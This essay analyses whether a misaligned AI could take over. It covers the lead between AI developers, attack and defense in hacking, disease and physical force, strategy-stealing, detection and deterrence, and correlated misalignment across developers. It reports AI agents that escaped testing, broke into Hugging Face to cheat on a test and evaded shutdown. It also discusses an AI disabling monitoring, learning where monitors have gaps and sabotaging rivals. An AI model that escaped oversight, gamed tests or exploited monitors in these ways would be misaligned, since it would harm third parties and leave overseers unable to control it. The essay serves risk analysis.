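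The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compares open-weight and closed models on an index of cyber skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry and Raschka looked at different models, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. But the cyber gap matters more for takeover, because an AI that wants power would probably have to break into computers, and its rivals would have to keep it out.

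Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI vary. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a four-month gap, based on a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

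Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so nobody should use a single set of benchmarks to compare models across several years. They also think nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The gap has therefore narrowed in paid work as well as on tests.

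All these figures describe released models. If the leader releases a model two months after finishing it, and its follower releases models as soon as they are finished, a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. If both companies hold their models back for two months, the public gap equals the real one.

In the lag-attack-defense model, a three-month gap means that the leader wins unless an attack takes more than three months to prepare, even though a gap that size is small for most customers. With a lag of six or seven months, an attack could take half a year to prepare and still succeed. Current models can't take over the world, but today's gaps are a rough guide to how far apart the companies might be when takeoff begins. If defenders prepare before then, with help from weaker AIs, they can shorten *D* and make up for some of the lag.

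### What a three-month lead is worth

A three-month gap between models may mean a small or a very large difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. The evaluation group METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at around seven months.

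Dividing a lead in time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings between two models, and the ratio of their horizons is 2 raised to that number. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead is 0.83 doublings, so the leading model's horizon is 1.8 times as long as the other's.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months (2019 to 2025) | Doubling every 3.6 months (November 2026) | Doubling every 2 weeks (hypothetical) |
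|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8,200 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 740,000 |

At the current pace, if the leader had a 27-hour horizon, its rival's would be about 15 hours. If horizons instead doubled every two weeks and the rival had a 27-hour horizon, the leader could complete tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work. Doubling every two weeks would be almost eight times the pace METR measured in November, and nobody has observed progress that fast. The largest numbers in the table represent tasks far too long for anyone to use as a test.

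Time horizon also does not measure an AI's power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results. The human completion times are for skilled people who are new to the project. AIs do worse on messier work, and their performance varies a lot between fields. None of the tasks tests whether an AI can keep a conspiracy secret for months or persuade soldiers to follow it, and a longer horizon does not by itself give an AI money or chips.

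METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A follower with a shorter horizon but more hardware could thus outperform the leader on work that divides into small pieces, which may include checking millions of lines of code for common errors. A long campaign in which each step depends on the last probably doesn't divide this way, so the leader's longer horizon would help more there.

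The estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The conversion above uses only the doubling time, so most of that error does not affect it. If METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and the reanalysis did not test for this.

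Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always take the same improvement in ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the human time doubles. Today's horizons are well past 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons with early models than on comparisons between today's leader and its rivals.

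A more serious objection is that benchmarks may overstate progress in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If horizons for real work doubled only once a year, an AI with a three-month lead would have a horizon about 1.2 times as long as its rival's. Such a small gap would make a balance between AIs more likely, provided that a takeover attempt resembles messy office work more than a benchmark.

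### Could AI research feed on itself?

Doubling times of a few weeks would probably require a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI so fast that progress keeps accelerating even without more hardware. The best recent evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, staff and computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

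The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. That drop could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, which would make gaps grow, or it could be an artifact of the benchmarks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

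The finding that AI speeds up research does not settle whether the speed-up will compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labor.
2. More labor increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

The METR results made him think the labor step is much stronger than he had believed, and he raised his estimates of the other two steps by less. Labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress while growth in computing power has not accelerated, so compute is not a strict bottleneck now, though it could become one later. Some improvements might also work only in larger models, in which case software alone would soon run out of things to improve.

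In a simple model, the loop's pace depends on how much each doubling of capability increases the available research effort, and how much more effort the next doubling needs because easy improvements have been used up. Suppose research effort grows by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling, and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling needs 1.3 times as much effort as the last, it takes 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, times as long, and ten doublings take about 23 months instead of the 40 they would take at a steady pace. If every doubling needs 1.7 times as much effort, each takes longer than the last, and ten take about 75 months. Whether progress explodes or slows down therefore depends on small differences in numbers that nobody has measured well.

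Even in the accelerating version, the leader would not gain an overwhelming advantage right away. When the leader finished its tenth doubling, a follower three months behind on the same path would be about two and a half doublings back, which would put the leader ahead by a factor of a little over five. It would take about 15 doublings before each one took only two weeks.

Davidson thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before the METR report but still far from certain, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without compounding. If that cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8, a three-month lead would be worth a factor of about 3 to 6, which is large but much smaller than the hypothetical factor of 90.

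Other models forecast when AIs will take over AI research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which estimates the time until AI research is almost fully automatic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation of the newer METR findings puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several powerful AIs to coexist because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up and competitors are close together. Diminishing returns would weaken the self-improvement loop, but if the loop were strong anyway, the closeness of competitors would offer little reassurance.

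An intelligence explosion would also have to end, at the latest when it reaches the limits of the available hardware. A follower three months behind on the same path would reach those limits three months after the leader, and the gap in capability would close. The leader would therefore have to finish its attack before the follower caught up, or use the time to prevent it from catching up, for example by sabotaging the follower's training or buying up the chips it needs.

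### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy, because it depends on physical data centers that a rival can't duplicate like software. A company with more of it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. This advantage matters more as AIs take over research, because adding chips then directly adds research labor. Export controls might hold Chinese companies back for this reason, although smuggling makes the controls less effective.

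Secrecy also widens leads. When METR published its findings about Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential details that might help competitors move faster. The company evidently thinks rivals could learn something useful even from an outsider's summary. That suggests ideas still spread easily once published, and that Anthropic has some ideas its rivals lack.

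Followers have several ways to catch up without making the same discoveries. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, built from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and help from American models. They single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and would be comparatively easy to stop.

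If American companies slowed down, a follower that depends mostly on copying would slow down with them, while one with strong research of its own would catch up. The same distinction matters if the leader speeds up. Distillation requires a stronger model's outputs, so it can't start until the leader offers the model to customers or someone gets in without permission. If the leader waits two months before release and the follower needs three more to collect outputs and train on them, the follower will always be at least five months behind on whatever it copies. That delay is tolerable when progress is slow, but it could make the follower miss a takeoff that lasts only a few months. A leader that stopped selling its best models would also end authorized access to the outputs that distillation needs.

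Anyone who steals the leading model's weights has an equally capable model as soon as they can run it, so their lag behind the leader falls to almost nothing. The lag starts to grow again if the thief has fewer chips or doesn't understand how to train the next version. A theft early in a takeoff might therefore leave the thief far behind by the end. A theft shortly before the leader's attack could give the thief an equally strong model but little time to prepare a defense. People who change jobs spread knowledge more slowly than theft does, but they can explain why a method works and help their new employer develop it further.

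These ways of catching up reduce the lag, but they may not give people an independent ally against a misaligned leader. A stolen copy has the same goals as the original, and a distilled model might pick up some of them. A close follower that shares the leader's goals could side with it instead of restraining it.

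## Whether defenders who hold most of the resources can stop an attacker

If no AI gets far ahead, a misaligned one that tries to take power will start with a small share of the world's computers, money and weapons. Governments, companies and ordinary people will hold most of the rest, and many of them will have capable AIs. Whether they can stop the attempt depends on how much their greater resources help, which differs greatly between hacking, disease and war.

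### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument for optimism relies on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain long-term influence, a group of humans with the same resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If this is true, and humans with aligned AIs hold 99 percent of the world's resources while a misaligned AI holds 1 percent, humans should keep about 99 percent of the influence over the future.

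The argument relies on symmetry. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1 percent of the resources and with AIs that plan as well as the misaligned one, then the groups and the misaligned AI are 100 players in the same position. None of them has a better strategy than the others, so each can expect about 1 percent of the influence, and the human groups together can expect about 99 percent.

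The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric board games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because if one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. Aligned AIs only have to plan as well as their opponent does and gather money, computing power and allies that people can later use however they like. They don't need to see what the opponent is doing.

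However, under the symmetry argument, an expected share of 1 percent could mean either that the AI ends up with 1 percent of the world or that it has a 1 percent chance of eliminating everyone else and taking all of it.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, but still considered it close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. Some readers found his list more convincing than this conclusion.

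He thought the most important failure was in alignment. If people can build powerful AIs but can't align them, then building a smarter AI is a good strategy for the misaligned AI but useless to everyone else. Resources that people own on paper could even help the attacker if the AIs managing them are also misaligned.

Some threats are also available to only one side. People need food, clean air and protection from disease, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten to release a plague, but people couldn't make the same threat in return. An AI that didn't mind destroying the world could demand half of everything in exchange for leaving it intact.

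The majority may also use its resources badly. A single AI can devote everything to gaining power, whereas people want to spend most of their wealth on other things. If an AI with 1 percent of the resources invests all of them and humans invest a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI accounts for about 9 percent of total investment. Humans would also have to coordinate thousands of organizations with different aims, while the AI might only have to coordinate copies of itself.

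Finally, some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. If the AI destroys its opponents in a surprise attack, they can't copy the strategy afterwards. They would have to realize that they had an enemy and act before it did.

However, a majority does not have to copy a minority's strategy to defeat it. Societies control burglary by locking doors and arresting people, and a large coalition could similarly cut off a rogue AI's electricity or seize its bank accounts.

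### A simple contest model

The contest formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest, with *m* set to 1 and a term added for effectiveness, can show how much these failures matter. Let *a* be the attacker's resources, *d* the defenders' resources, and *e* the attacker's effectiveness, meaning how much it achieves with each unit of resources compared with the defenders. The attacker's chance of winning is then

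*ea*/(*ea* + *d*).

If *e* is 1, the attacker's chance equals its share of the resources, as in the symmetry argument. Surprise and ruthlessness raise *e*, while the need to hide lowers it. Poor coordination among the defenders reduces *d*, because resources that nobody uses against the attacker don't count. Here are the results for an attacker with 5 percent of the resources against defenders with 95 percent:

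| Attacker's effectiveness (*e*) | All defenders respond | A third of defenders respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 21% | 44% |
| 19 | 50% | 75% |

An attacker five times as effective as the defenders still loses about 80% of the time if all the defenders respond. If only a third respond, the contest is nearly even. Organizing the defenders could therefore matter as much as making them stronger.

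Nobody has measured *e* for an AI, and *m* is just as uncertain. If *m* is 2, a resource advantage counts for more, and an attacker with an *e* of 5 wins only 6 percent of the time against all the defenders. If a third of them respond, it wins 38 percent of the time. People therefore lose even more in this version by failing to act together.

### Hacking

Most of the evidence about attack and defense with AI comes from computer security. An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw, so a defender has to worry about all of them. If a company's software contains 1,000 serious flaws, the company has fixed 95 percent of them, and an attacker finds 50 of the 1,000 at random, the chance that at least one of those 50 still works is about 92 percent. If the company has fixed 99 percent, the chance is about 39 percent. Defenders with most of the world's computing power can search for flaws far more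 thoroughly than an attacker can, but this only protects them if they fix nearly everything they find.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it let about 50 organizations use the model to secure important software through a program called Project Glasswing.

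The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems.

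Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws (plausible range: three to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations rose in May to more than three times their 2025 level, but the organizations had also begun to spend much more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose developers had already used several AI tools. If such jumps in exploitation continue, they will favor attackers, who need to exploit flaws, while defenders benefit mainly from finding them.

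Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from late May, says the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of those in open-source software to its maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repaired their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

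The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes strange and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. He was writing early, since developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public. But progress was still slow after almost five months, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records on behalf of a security company. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached the software's maintainers. Its list of individual flaws showed 202 fixed, while its dashboard showed 421 fixed. Maintainers also considered many of the flaws less serious than Claude had.

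A head start helps less if people can't use it in time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on narrow hacking tasks and about seven in simulated network attacks, a gap similar to the one Barry measured. Defenders may therefore have only half a year after a new hacking ability appears before anyone can download a model that has it.

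Defenders' work is also harder to automate. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument. An attacker's AI can easily tell whether a break-in worked, and little is lost if it fails. A defender's AI often can't tell whether it has prevented anything, and a mistaken repair could shut down the company it is protecting. A person therefore has to approve its more drastic actions, which slows it down.

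As of September, though, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that defenders would hold out against an AI trying to take over, because criminals usually want money and most of them had no access to the best models.

Hacking thus seems to favor attackers for now, mainly because repairs take so long, but the balance could shift toward defenders in the long run. Developers can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Mathematical proofs can also rule out whole classes of flaws in some programs, such as seL4. These measures don't help organizations that still run old software, such as a hospital using programs from ten years ago.

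### The Hugging Face incident

Defenders faced a real opponent in 2026, when AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized message between agents to May 12. One internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the earlier activity was. They repaired the affected system and let testing resume. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and over the following weekend they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

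Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it uses language models to sort through security alerts, and that they helped it connect several warning signs. It closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days, but it did not yet know whose AI had attacked it.

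Even after the agents were driven out of one company, they remained active on OpenAI's own networks until July 19, when an alert there led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The alert came 68 days after the first message. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

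The incident offers some support for the view that weaker AIs can help contain stronger ones. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety rules blocked the requests because the models couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which trailed the best closed models in hacking. But GLM-5.2 was reconstructing what the agents had done, which is easier than outwitting them during an attack. The refusals also show that rules meant to prevent misuse can hinder defenders without restricting the attacker.

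These agents were trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world. An AI planning a takeover would presumably have tried harder to stay hidden and avoided attacking a company that was likely to notice. OpenAI took worryingly long to stop these agents, given that they weren't especially careful. It called the incident a "warning shot".

OpenAI improved its security, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported another escape in September. According to *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026), monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, a large improvement on July. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If monitoring catches 95 percent of escapes but the shutdown works only 60 percent of the time, the two together stop 57 percent.

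### Disease and physical force

An attacker probably has a bigger advantage with biological weapons than with hacking. A contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, whereas defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and deliver it to billions of people. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but mass vaccination in Europe and North America didn't begin until December, and that was exceptionally fast. An AI also can't fall ill, so a pandemic would be less dangerous to it than to any human attacker.

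There is much less direct evidence about AI here. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found capabilities improving rapidly in every domain it tested, with models quickly overtaking human experts. But tests of what a model knows can't show whether it could carry out an attack. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. An AI would also need people or laboratory robots to do the physical work, which would give suppliers and coworkers a chance to notice.

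Defenders can prepare without knowing which disease to expect. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine wastewater testing would help against many pathogens, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Much of this takes years to put in place, so starting after an attack would do little good.

Until robots can replace the workers who supply an AI with chips and electricity, a plague that killed those workers would harm the AI too. The AI might still threaten to release one, and people might not dare to assume it was bluffing.

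Defenders have the advantage in physical force for now, because tanks, missiles and robot factories take months or years to build and are hard to hide. An AI with 5 percent of the world's resources would have little chance of conquering the rest unless it gained control of existing weapons, either by hacking them or by persuading the people who command them. Armed forces have protections against both.

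Cheap drones may be making surprise attacks more effective. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to damage or destroy bombers that cost far more. Yet Russia kept fighting. A first strike can do terrible damage without giving the attacker lasting control, which an AI takeover would require.

| Domain | Side favored today | Main reason | What could change the balance |
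|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Attacker, moderately | Defenders fix flaws more slowly than AIs find them | Faster repairs and software with mathematical proofs of security |
| Disease | Attacker, strongly | Diseases spread faster than people can make and deliver treatments | Cleaner air, early detection and protective equipment |
| Physical force | Defenders | Armies and factories are large, visible and mostly in human hands | Cheap drones and automated weapons factories |

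These are rough judgments, and the last column includes changes that would help either side. An attacker can also choose where to strike. If success in any one domain were enough for a takeover, excellent defenses in the other two would not protect people. An attacker that tried three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have about a 27 percent chance of succeeding in at least one.

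Today a takeover would probably require success in more than one domain. Hacking alone doesn't hold territory, and an AI that released a plague would still need a way to run power plants. If an AI must succeed in two domains and has an independent 10 percent chance in each, its overall chance is 1 percent. This protection will weaken as people connect more weapons, factories and robots to computers, because a successful hacker will then control more of the physical world.

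### Surprise against numbers

Attackers often say they need to be lucky only once. This is their greatest advantage when a failed attempt does them little harm, as with a hacker who can try thousands of passwords without getting caught.

Long attacks give defenders a similar advantage. If an attacker has to complete 32 steps, as in the AI Security Institute's simulation, and each step carries an independent 5 percent risk of detection, it has a 19 percent chance of going unnoticed. At 10 percent risk per step, that chance falls to about 3 percent. Real steps aren't independent, though. An AI that disables the monitoring system early on might face almost no risk afterwards, so defenders need a separate way to check that the system still works.

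Defenders also have to obey the law, and a company is usually liable for what its AI does. If its defensive AI traces an intruder to somebody else's server, it generally can't legally break in and delete the intruder, whereas a rogue AI that ignores the law can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto any computer it can enter. Even the police would have few grounds to stop an AI that did nothing illegal until the last moment.

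A government could give defensive AIs more freedom to act, but an AI with permission to enter any computer would be dangerous if it were misaligned or if officials abused it. Some people might also want their AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would govern better, and defenders would then face an AI that was doing what its owner intended.

Unlike a fugitive, lawful defenders can hire experts, buy chips and warn one another openly. Hugging Face, for example, brought in outside specialists and reported the break-in to the police. In the contest model, these advantages lower the attacker's *e* and increase the share of defenders who respond. But they help only after someone recognizes the attack and tells the others. The OpenAI team that saw the first signs in May belonged to a company with ample resources to stop the agents, but for weeks those resources made almost no difference.

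### The attacker's dilemma

Security specialists often speak of the defender's dilemma, which is that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. In 2009 the security expert Richard Bejtlich described the reverse, in which an intruder already inside a network has to avoid leaving any sign of its presence, because the defenders need to spot only one. David Bianco, another specialist, called this the attacker's dilemma. A bigger attack leaves more traces, and taking over the world would be an enormous operation, so an AI attempting it would have many opportunities to give itself away.

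The risk of detection might also deter an attack. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied adversaries that are willing to cheat, but only if they are unlikely to get caught. Whether the risk deters an AI depends on what it could gain and lose compared with keeping the peace, as in a leading AI's decision whether to attack a rival. Suppose an AI wins whenever it isn't caught, and would lose four times as much by getting caught as it would gain by winning. A detection risk just above 20 percent is then enough to deter it. Even near-certain detection might not deter an AI that is about to be retired and has little to lose.

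Defenders can keep secret how good their monitoring is. An AI that knows about one alarm may suspect others, and hidden tests can make it doubt whether an apparent opportunity is real. Secrecy works best while the AI is unsure of its surroundings. An AI that helps design the monitoring, as AIs increasingly do, could learn exactly where the gaps are.

To deter an attacker, defenders must be able to watch the places where it could prepare, survive its attack, identify it and punish it. The main objection to the attacker's dilemma is that a superintelligent AI could undermine all of these conditions. It might invent a weapon nobody had thought to look for, build it underground or in space, and keep enough hidden copies of itself that retaliation would be pointless. Evidence from ordinary hacking would then be a poor guide, because defenders there know roughly what an attacker can do.

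This objection is very strong if one superintelligent AI faces much weaker defenders. It is less decisive if the defenders have AIs of similar ability and far more computing power, since they could search for the same weapons and for ways to detect them. But discovering a weapon does not always reveal a defense against it. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons from 1949, and neither found a reliable way to stop a large missile attack. They relied on the threat of retaliation, which worked partly because neither government could hide its cities.

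## Whether AIs from different developers go wrong in the same way

The defenders in the contest model had AIs that worked for them. If those AIs are misaligned too, the defenders are much weaker than you would expect from their share of the world's resources. People can find allies among the AIs only if some stay on their side when others don't. This is unlikely if misalignment is correlated, meaning that separately built AIs tend to be misaligned together because their developers share methods, data or incentives.

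In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made an early case for expecting a homogeneous takeoff, in which the AIs in use are much alike, especially in whether they are aligned. Training a powerful model costs far more than running it, so its developer can deploy many copies, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to license the model than to train their own. A rival that trains its own, such as a government that refuses to depend on a foreign model, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Once AIs help build their successors, they are likely to pass on their alignment or misalignment.

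Hubinger thought it quite plausible that AI would develop slowly at many organizations and still be basically the same everywhere. Either nearly all AIs would then be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned, so people with aligned AIs would seldom face misaligned ones. He also expected fewer warnings, because deceptive AIs that can coordinate might all wait for the same moment to act.

Hubinger's forecast about licensing has come only partly true. Many companies rent the same few models, but at least six developers train leading models of their own, so whether AIs go wrong in the same way depends largely on how alike those models are. Another researcher objected at the time that similar algorithms need not produce similar alignment, because developers fine-tune their models (train them further on narrower data) for very different tasks. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general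 system mostly determines which task it does. He didn't expect it to change whether the system was really trying to do what people wanted.

### What developers have in common

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers train them to predict text, much of it from the same internet, and then adjust them using feedback from human or AI raters. A flaw could enter at any of these steps. For example, if raters at every developer prefer convincing answers to correct ones, every developer's models will learn to give convincing answers even when those answers are wrong.

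Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that learns to deceive early in its training. Feedback from humans, feedback from AIs, and supervision of a stronger model by a weaker one, which are all cheap to add to today's training, shared almost all their failure conditions. The most expensive methods mostly failed under other conditions. Dung and Mai reached these judgments by reasoning rather than experiment and call them exploratory. But the judgments suggest that competition could make AIs more alike. A company that adopts a safer but slower method risks falling behind, so every company has a reason to choose the same cheap ones.

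Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, creates a more direct link. The learning model will probably pick up visible habits, such as flattery. It is less clear that it would pick up a goal the other model was hiding, because a scheming model's everyday answers may look just like an honest model's. The link is strongest between copies of the same model, because everyone who runs one depends on a single training process.

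### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned AI. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41 percent. If their results are perfectly correlated, all five succeed or all five fail, and the chance is only 10 percent. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should average them, which gives about 25 percent.

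Adding developers helps much less in the mixed case than in the independent one. With 50 developers, the chance rises only to 55 percent, because the extra developers make no difference if all 50 succeed or fail together.

Whether correlation harms people depends on how many allies they need. The average number of aligned AIs is 0.5 out of five in every version of the example, and correlation only makes it more likely that all five turn out the same way.

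| Aligned AIs that people need | Independent | Even mixture | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

If people need only one aligned AI, perhaps because it can expose the others, correlation between the AIs' failures cuts people's chances by up to three-quarters. If they need a majority, correlation helps them, because three independent developers would rarely all build aligned AIs. Correlation helps even more if a single misaligned AI could do irreparable damage, because all five would then have to be aligned. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, all five would be aligned once in 100,000 times with independent developers and once in ten with perfectly correlated ones.

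### Do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured whether present models make the same mistakes, though nobody can yet measure whether future AIs will be misaligned together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of 14,042 questions and 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong answers. In another set, with 12,032 questions and 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

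Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. In the first set, sharing a company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while a typical increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about five. In the second set, sharing a company raised agreement by about seven points, and a typical increase in accuracy raised it by about one. Accuracy raised agreement in both sets even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies, so the best models tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them.

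Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong answers tempting, and humans fall for the same ones. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right one and be marked wrong, which could make good models' errors look more alike than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another problem. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar good models are. A standard correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

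(observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

If the two models matched on 91 percent of questions, the score would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by allowing for each model's confidence. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

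Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to make models more diverse. Both findings are preliminary, but they suggest that shared training matters more than shared architecture. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that uses a competitor's AI to check its own may therefore miss faults that the two share.

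Comparing models in pairs can also hide how often they all fail at once. For example, suppose three AIs have four equally likely outcomes: all three are misaligned, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each AI is misaligned half the time, and any two of them are independent of each other. Yet all three are misaligned a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if all three were independent.

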